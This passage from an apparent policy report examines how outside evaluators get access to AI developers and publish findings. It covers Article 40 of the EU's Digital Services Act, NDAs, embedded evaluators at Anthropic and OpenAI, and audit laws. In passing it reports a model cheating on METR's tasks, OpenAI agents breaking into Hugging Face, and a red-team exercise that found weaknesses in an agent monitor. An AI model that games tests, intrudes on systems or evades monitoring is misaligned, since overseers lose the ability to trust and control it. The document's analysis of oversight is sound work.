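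Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the two measures were comparable and the emergency changes affected only the algorithmic feed, the normal algorithm would have shown about 22 percent less than the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 is 0.78). The measures are not really comparable, since one counts posts by users with repeated misinformation reports and the other counts news from unreliable outlets. The calculation still suggests that the criticism reduces the reported difference without reversing it.

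The feed study's researchers stood by their process and results, according to Jackson's *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024). They had acknowledged in the paper that a different algorithm might have produced different results. That is a fair defense of the experiment, since random assignment still gave a valid comparison for those three months, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know what Facebook's algorithm normally does. The editors of *Science* took the criticism seriously enough to publish an editorial alongside it, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024).

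Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Meta has not published a full list of the changes and their dates. A leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write describes 12 of them. Meta withdrew some in late November or early December, so the algorithm apparently changed more than once during the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues needed Meta's own data to criticize its study, and by 2024 the company had not updated that dataset for two years. Meta had no similar partnership for the 2024 election.

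*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that experiments on individuals are poorly suited to measuring effects on a whole society, a separate problem that better access would not solve. If one user gets a chronological feed while all their friends keep the algorithmic one, the friends still post and argue as before. Studies of chatbots have the same difficulty. An experiment might show that losing access to Claude barely changes one programmer's wages, even if its use by every programmer changes wages a good deal.

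Anthropic's pilot improves on the Meta project in some ways. The teams asked their own questions and received results within months, and the public can download those results. But the pilot had no independent observer like Wagner, and the teams couldn't watch anyone analyze the raw data. Even METR's embedded team can't see customer data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Wagner's phrase about the Meta project also fits the pilot. The most useful precaution for the next pilot would be to give researchers, before they begin, a dated log of every change to the model, its system prompt and its safeguards during the sampling period.

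### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has tried to let researchers get data without needing companies' permission. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest platforms and search engines. The research must concern what the law calls systemic risks to the EU, including harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights.

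A researcher applies to a national regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request and decides how the researcher may use the data, for instance on a secure system. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative. The main difference from the Meta and Anthropic arrangements is that the regulator makes the decision.

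The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025, so the procedure has a short track record. The best-known penalty came in December 2025, when the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to publicly available data, which a separate part of Article 40 covers. Bagchi and colleagues thought the law could allow independent audits "if properly enforced", but access to private records will be harder to enforce than access to public posts.

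It is uncertain whether Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers AI chat services. A service falls under the article only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. But the law defines a platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't do that. A designation that covered only search might leave out the conversations about loneliness, medicine or debt that researchers most want to study. Regulators can more easily apply the law to a chatbot built into an already designated platform, as Grok is into X. Smaller services, or those used mainly by businesses, may never reach the user threshold.

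Article 40 would help most with questions that researchers can answer from existing records, such as what share of conversations in each language end in a refusal. Researchers could also ask for labeled samples to measure a classifier's errors, if the company has them. The article doesn't give anyone the right to run an experiment like the feed study, because it only requires companies to hand over data, not to change their product for a random group of users.

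## Invited evaluators and control over what they publish

Article 40 puts a regulator between the researcher and the company. An outside group that wants to test an unreleased model usually has no regulator to turn to and gets only the access the developer agrees to in a contract. The contract also determines what the group may disclose afterward.

### Confidentiality agreements and approval

A developer that shares an unreleased model usually asks the evaluator to sign a nondisclosure agreement, a promise not to pass on confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies typically ask the same of other firms they work with, but an evaluator's job is to inform people outside the company. If a conclusion depends on confidential information, the developer may be able to block the conclusion by refusing to let the evaluator disclose that information. A contract seen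 by Reuters shows that some developers' agreements with evaluators contain such a restriction.

Evaluators' findings have often reached the public through the developer's own documents. In July 2025, OpenAI said it had worked with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, among others, and reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). That leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. An assessor can still find a claim false, but the developer may have chosen which claims to test.

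For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post. In a footnote, it added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

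The conclusions OpenAI could have blocked were probably the ones a government would most want. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure. It judged, partly from test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR was also reassured about OpenAI's ability to catch dangerous behavior, partly because the company had told it about internal incidents.

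METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its report only for confidential material, and METR says the review changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. This claim is more credible because METR volunteered the weakness of its own position. METR also defends the review on the grounds that developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential. But an informal understanding protects an evaluator only while the developer chooses to honor it, and a developer has little reason to break it over a broadly reassuring report.

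Anthropic writes its own reports on the risks its models pose, and METR publishes critiques of them. For a review in October 2025, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. In both reviews, METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence, so that readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust. Other evaluators could easily mark their conclusions in the same way.

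### A report that no company could veto

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. Each company gave METR nonpublic information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its nonpublic information could appear in the public report, but it had no right to approve that report as a whole.

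The companies had other ways to limit what the public learned. Until a company approved the release of any information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not announce its departure. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. Participants could also redact or anonymize information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so a number of supporting details were left out without notice. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits and additions after they commented.

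METR also admits that its reliance on good working relationships with developers influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and how often it contested redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Cutting weak claims is ordinary editing, but if an evaluator cuts unflattering ones more readily than flattering ones, the report will favor the company even though every sentence is accurate. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a regulator would find such comparisons useful in deciding whom to inspect first. It stands by its conclusions and says future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure.

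### How selective publication misleads readers

Suppose evaluators complete 20 evaluations of a developer's models, and 8 of them, or 40 percent, are unfavorable. The developer allows all 12 favorable reports to be published but blocks half of the unfavorable ones. Readers see 16 reports, of which 4, or 25 percent, are unfavorable. Even if all 16 reports are correct, readers will think the developer's record is better than it is.

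If *u* is the true share of unfavorable evaluations and *b* is the share of those that the developer blocks, the share readers see is

*u*(1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *ub*)

In the example, this is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percent. If the developer blocked three quarters of the unfavorable reports instead of half, readers would see 2 unfavorable reports out of 14, or 14 percent.

Suppose that 20 evaluations take place, 4 reports never appear, and 4 of the 16 published reports are unfavorable. Readers who know about the missing reports can work out that between 4 and 8 of the 20 evaluations, or 20 to 40 percent, were unfavorable. If they also have reason to think that developers rarely block good news, they would expect the true figure to be near the top of that range. When companies withdraw silently, readers don't know that any evaluations are missing, so they can't make this calculation. Disclosure probably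 also makes blocking less common, because a company that withdraws publicly has to explain why.

The argument for letting companies leave without public disclosure is that they sometimes have innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff, and might refuse to join if leaving would look like an admission of guilt. This may have been a reasonable concession to get four competitors into an untried process, but it is harder to justify once the process is familiar. METR has tentatively planned another round for late 2026 and could at least publish the number of companies that started it.

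Redactions can cause the same problem within a single report. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a developer's monitoring catches most misbehavior by its agents, and the developer removes the results for one group of agents that the monitoring often misses. Readers who don't know about the removal will assume the conclusion applies to all the agents. Marking the removal with a black bar helps only a little, because companies also redact harmless details. The evaluator should say how the missing material affects the conclusion, for instance that the monitoring is weaker for some agents than the published figures suggest. This warns readers without telling an attacker which agents to use.

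Counting blocked reports and redactions misses changes in wording and order. For example, an evaluator may keep every finding but move the worst one from the first page to the tenth.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI. OpenAI influenced the wording of their report, among other things. The researchers initially had two days on site, which grew to six over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had accepted the first set and left on schedule, they would have based their report on seriously incomplete records.

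The three researchers had at most 18 working days on site between them, too few to read everything themselves. According to Mother Jones, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents had far worse judgment than human researchers. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterward that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, considers the study incomplete. Greenblatt's comments give good reason to doubt any claim that something did not happen, because an agent could easily have missed it. They matter less for events that a researcher confirmed by reading the transcript.

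OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback, although they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. This went further than OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation two months earlier, which METR said had not changed the tone. The changes in emphasis matter a good deal for officials who read only the summary.

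The researchers also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their drafting, editing and redactions. The concern is understandable, because a harsh report could lead another company to refuse outside investigators. But this concern means a developer can get gentler treatment by letting investigators in. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

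### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also published seven principles for assessments. These would give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

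That month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to developers, and protection from retaliation.

In private talks, the companies apparently offered less than they had promised publicly. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. One person said Anthropic had changed its position in talks with some evaluators by October 8. The companies were worried about losing trade secrets. They discussed having employees observe the embedded teams at work, and preventing anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

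Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters' sources were anonymous and may have wanted to pressure the companies. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted the right to approve reports by at least some embedded evaluators.

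According to Reuters, METR proposed on October 14 that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. That month METR also published a proposal for assessing how a developer's unreleased models behave. Ideally, METR's researchers would have access to the developer's code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

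### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day Anthropic announced that METR was already getting something close to this. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to study this material and publish their reasoned conclusions instead.

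Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers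 employee-level access*, the company also encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

These terms address most of the weaknesses that METR described in its pilot. The company gave up its veto, readers can learn about contested redactions, and METR can examine how Anthropic itself behaves. The ban on seeing the architecture is probably a minor obstacle to studying incidents or monitoring. It could matter more if Anthropic changed how its models reason, because the architecture affects how much of that reasoning appears in readable words.

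The team's small size is a more obvious limit. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. METR could publish a list of what it examined, so that readers don't mistake an unexamined area for a safe one.

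The first tier gives evaluators much less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Requiring approval is easier to justify for this subject than for most, since a careless sentence could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid annoying the company until then. Anthropic could remove most of that pressure by promoting evaluators on a fixed schedule unless they leak confidential information or do poor work.

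### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

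METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behavior, which goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and learns from scores. METR can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts, and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

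Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months examining training, evaluations and the models' use inside the company. That is about 500 days of work, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face inquiry. Apollo will publish one report on the incentives that training creates and another on evaluations, internal use and detection.

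Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller job. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They will have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts. They can ask for more, and will report what they asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected their conclusions. These disclosures will help the next evaluator that negotiates with OpenAI.

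Goodfire will examine the internal computations of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. This looks more like help with OpenAI's research than an outside check on it.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Duration | Staff interviews | Internal messages | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Began in October 2026 | Staff encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Access to internal systems roughly equal to that of risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
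| METR at OpenAI | Misalignment in one large training run | Short pilot | None listed | No Slack | Publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could subvert controls unnoticed | Four months | Approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | No Slack | Two reports; can explain how redactions affect conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected researchers | No Slack | One report; redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
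| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Short pilot | None listed | No Slack | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests fail to detect deception in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. The restriction applies to good and bad results alike, but it hides results about the models that may pose the greatest risk. Apollo Research warned in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release.

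Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's terms as quoted by the newsletter thezvi. This protects OpenAI from false or careless remarks, but it also makes some true ones almost impossible to use. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had asked the team to ignore an alarm, there might be no document to prove it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

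### Altman's pledge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

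thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An embedded evaluator is unusually well placed to do this, because the evidence is mostly in internal messages, meeting notes and the memories of staff. The newsletter still welcomes the agreements, since the partners are credible and the investigations are worth doing.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

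OpenAI is right about the lack of standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a separate commercial arrangement, made the same point in September. But Anthropic gave METR employee-like access a month later without waiting for standards. The terms Altman promised are also hard to reconcile with those OpenAI signed. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires employee-equivalent access but accepted less in November, presumably because it thought limited access was better than none.

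OpenAI may still move closer to the pledge. It intends to follow the Transluce pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027 that covers more models and examines how test results affect release decisions. Transluce's first six weeks should end in mid-January. Transluce's account of what OpenAI refused will be better evidence of the company's intentions than the pledge or the criticism.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

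The limits on staff interviews attracted more suspicion because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He understood this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies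 on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the three researchers' joint letter says he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said instead that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, and it denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Its full statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also repeats its commitment to embed outside assessors. OpenAI did not say exactly what the researchers had shared or with whom.

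Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule on sharing information while doing what they reasonably considered their jobs. Companies often have good reasons to keep employment matters private, but employees who don't know which conversations led to the dismissals can't tell which conversations are safe to have.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Later events only partly support him. According to METR's list of its work, on October 22 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI then signed the November agreement and kept working with METR, but on narrower terms than METR wanted. Korbak called Altman's pledge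 an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

OpenAI could reassure its staff without discussing the three cases by publishing a list of what employees may share with embedded assessors and promising not to punish anyone who stays within it. This would extend to employees the protection from retaliation that the open letter demands for evaluators. Employees still could not safely report anything outside the list, so assessors would also need a private channel to the board committee.

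### Trade secrets and security

Developers reasonably worry about confidentiality. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models, how much compute it uses, and which experiments failed. This information could save a rival a lot of time and money. METR has staff inside Anthropic and works with OpenAI, Google and Meta, so a careless remark could reveal one company's secrets to another. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include "cool off periods", presumably to limit how soon someone can move from one company to a competitor.

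Evaluators can also be easier to attack than the companies they study. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen an API key for public models earlier in the year and had later searched its public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But METR is an attractive target because it is a small nonprofit that holds confidential material from four leading developers, and a developer can reasonably ask how well it protects that material. METR's use of company hardware at Anthropic reduces the risk.

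Every measure the companies discussed has side effects. An employee who watches the evaluators work can stop them from copying a file, but can also see what they are investigating and discourage staff from speaking openly. Barring one person from working at two developers at once makes sense, and an evaluation organization can comply by using separate teams. Extending the ban to the whole organization would be much worse, because specialist evaluators are scarce and governments need some of them to compare developers.

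Disputes are difficult when information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a step in training accidentally rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. The developer may have spent millions of dollars perfecting that step and will not want to describe it to competitors. The public needs to know that the training encourages concealment, but doesn't need the technical details. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI tries to address both concerns by letting OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

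A company can still cite confidentiality to hide something embarrassing, so someone has to settle disputes over redactions. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. This is better than leaving the decision to the employee who requested the redaction, but the committee is part of the organization being examined. An outside arbitrator allowed to read the full report could decide more credibly whether a passage contains a real secret.

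Waiting can settle some of the remaining disputes. METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol already let it freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public. Future contracts could also set an expiry date for each redaction, after which the developer would have to justify keeping it. Details of a working attack might stay secret for years, while the score of a model the developer has replaced could probably be published within months.

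## Government institutes and legal duties to admit evaluators

When an evaluator and a developer can't agree on terms, a government can test models itself through a public institute or pass laws that oblige developers to give outsiders access. Britain and the United States have relied mainly on institutes, which still have to ask the developer for access.

### What a public institute adds

Taxpayers fund a public institute, so it doesn't depend on a developer's grants. Its staff can also hold security clearances, which matters when testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A private group can collect the model's answers, but much of the information needed to judge them is classified. A government evaluator can show the answers to weapons specialists.

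According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American institute's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. The announcement introduced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Meta was not among the five companies, and no law required it to sign an agreement.

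The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model either. In a July 2025 memorandum with the British government, OpenAI promised to share more technical information with the institute, but the memorandum is not legally binding. Developers have still given the institute details of their safeguards and access to unreleased models, though sometimes for only a few days.

The institutes vary in how much they publish about their tests. In late 2024 they released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave mostly combined results, without naming the models. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST announced only the total, which doesn't show how many of the models had serious problems, and did not say CAISI had a right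 to publish the results.

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that could give the US government more time. It provides for access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before their broader release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 business days, close to the minimum that evaluators have asked for. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order only encourages developers to take part and expressly disclaims any intent to create a licensing system.

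### Duties to publish and duties to admit

Politicians may describe a law as "transparency" if it makes developers publish their own test results, even when no one else can check them. They may also use the word for a law that makes developers admit outsiders but lets those outsiders tell the public little. The table therefore separates the duty to admit outsiders from everything else.

| Measure | Must developers admit outsiders? | Who chooses the outsider? | Status in December 2026 |
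|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission requires it | The Commission | Commission can enforce it since August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories must, with exceptions | The developer | Voluntary; in use |
| California SB 53 | No | – | In force |
| California SB 813 | No | The state approves organizations; developers may hire them | Enacted; approvals due by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for a yearly audit | Presumably the developer | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
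| New York RAISE Act | No | – | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Yes, for large developers | The developer; the largest must use a licensed organization | Bill; not passed |
| White House accord | Only as a promise | Presumably the developer | Signed September 29, 2026; not enforceable |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers may do this testing themselves, but the European Commission can request documents from them. If the documents don't settle whether a developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of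 its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further on outside testing, but only for developers that sign it. Signing gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for the most serious risks before its release, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. In the second case, the developer must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

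Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. A minor update probably doesn't need a new round of outside tests, and specialist evaluators are scarce. But the developer is the first to judge whether its model is similar enough and whether it searched seriously enough for evaluators. The code also leaves room for argument over how much access is appropriate, which is why Charnock and colleagues tried to define it with their AL1 to AL3 scale.

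After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing within the code's rules. This is close to the safe harbor researchers have asked for since 2024, although the developer still sets the criteria for who gets it.

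The developer sends its full report on a model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore learn little more than it knew before, even if the regulator is well informed.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information rather than admit outside evaluators. It covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. A developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments,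 but can comply by truthfully reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about evaluators. Under SB 813, a state agency can designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) that show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These laws could help a buyer tell a serious evaluator from a weak one. But as Kalkar and colleagues point out, SB 813 does not require any developer to obtain an evaluation, so a designated organization may have no model to test.

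Connecticut is trying to give companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation. Under a pilot with up to five approved organizations, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This might attract companies that worry about lawsuits, but companies with problems to hide have less reason to apply.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Under SB 315, large frontier developers must be audited every year from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditor must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but that the law names no authority to designate auditors. If developers hire their own auditors, as companies normally do for financial audits, the competence and independence requirements are all that stops them from choosing friendly ones.

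Broadband Breakfast describes the Illinois audits as checks on compliance with the safeguards the law requires. Compliance is easier to audit than safety, because auditors can use records to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but they can't tell from those records whether the tests were the right ones.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill addresses this gap with two kinds of review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer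 could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months.

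Both kinds of reviewer would have a right of access to the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer could impose security rules, which for the annual audit could include working on the company's premises and limits on taking notes. The IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report.

Under the bill, an IVO would also send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. This would prevent the developer from softening the wording before the government saw it, an opportunity OpenAI had with the Hugging Face report. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for the redactions. If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction went too far, the department would review it. Evaluators and journalists could not start such a review, although they may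 be the most likely to notice a suspicious gap.

The bill has made little progress. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats then won both houses in the midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so Trahan will almost certainly have to introduce a new version.

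The two versions differ crucially in how they treat state law. The July bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on outside audits, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those the bill targets. Trahan's new outline would let states keep laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry wants a single standard, arguing that conflicting state rules raise costs. That is a fair concern for small firms, but the companies these laws cover have spent at least hundreds of millions of dollars on AI and can probably afford a second auditor.

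OpenAI supports the mandatory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Even if the bill passed quickly, assessments would not start soon. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers might not have to retain an IVO until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the bill became law in March 2027 and the first such license followed in early 2028, a developer might not need an IVO until early 2029.

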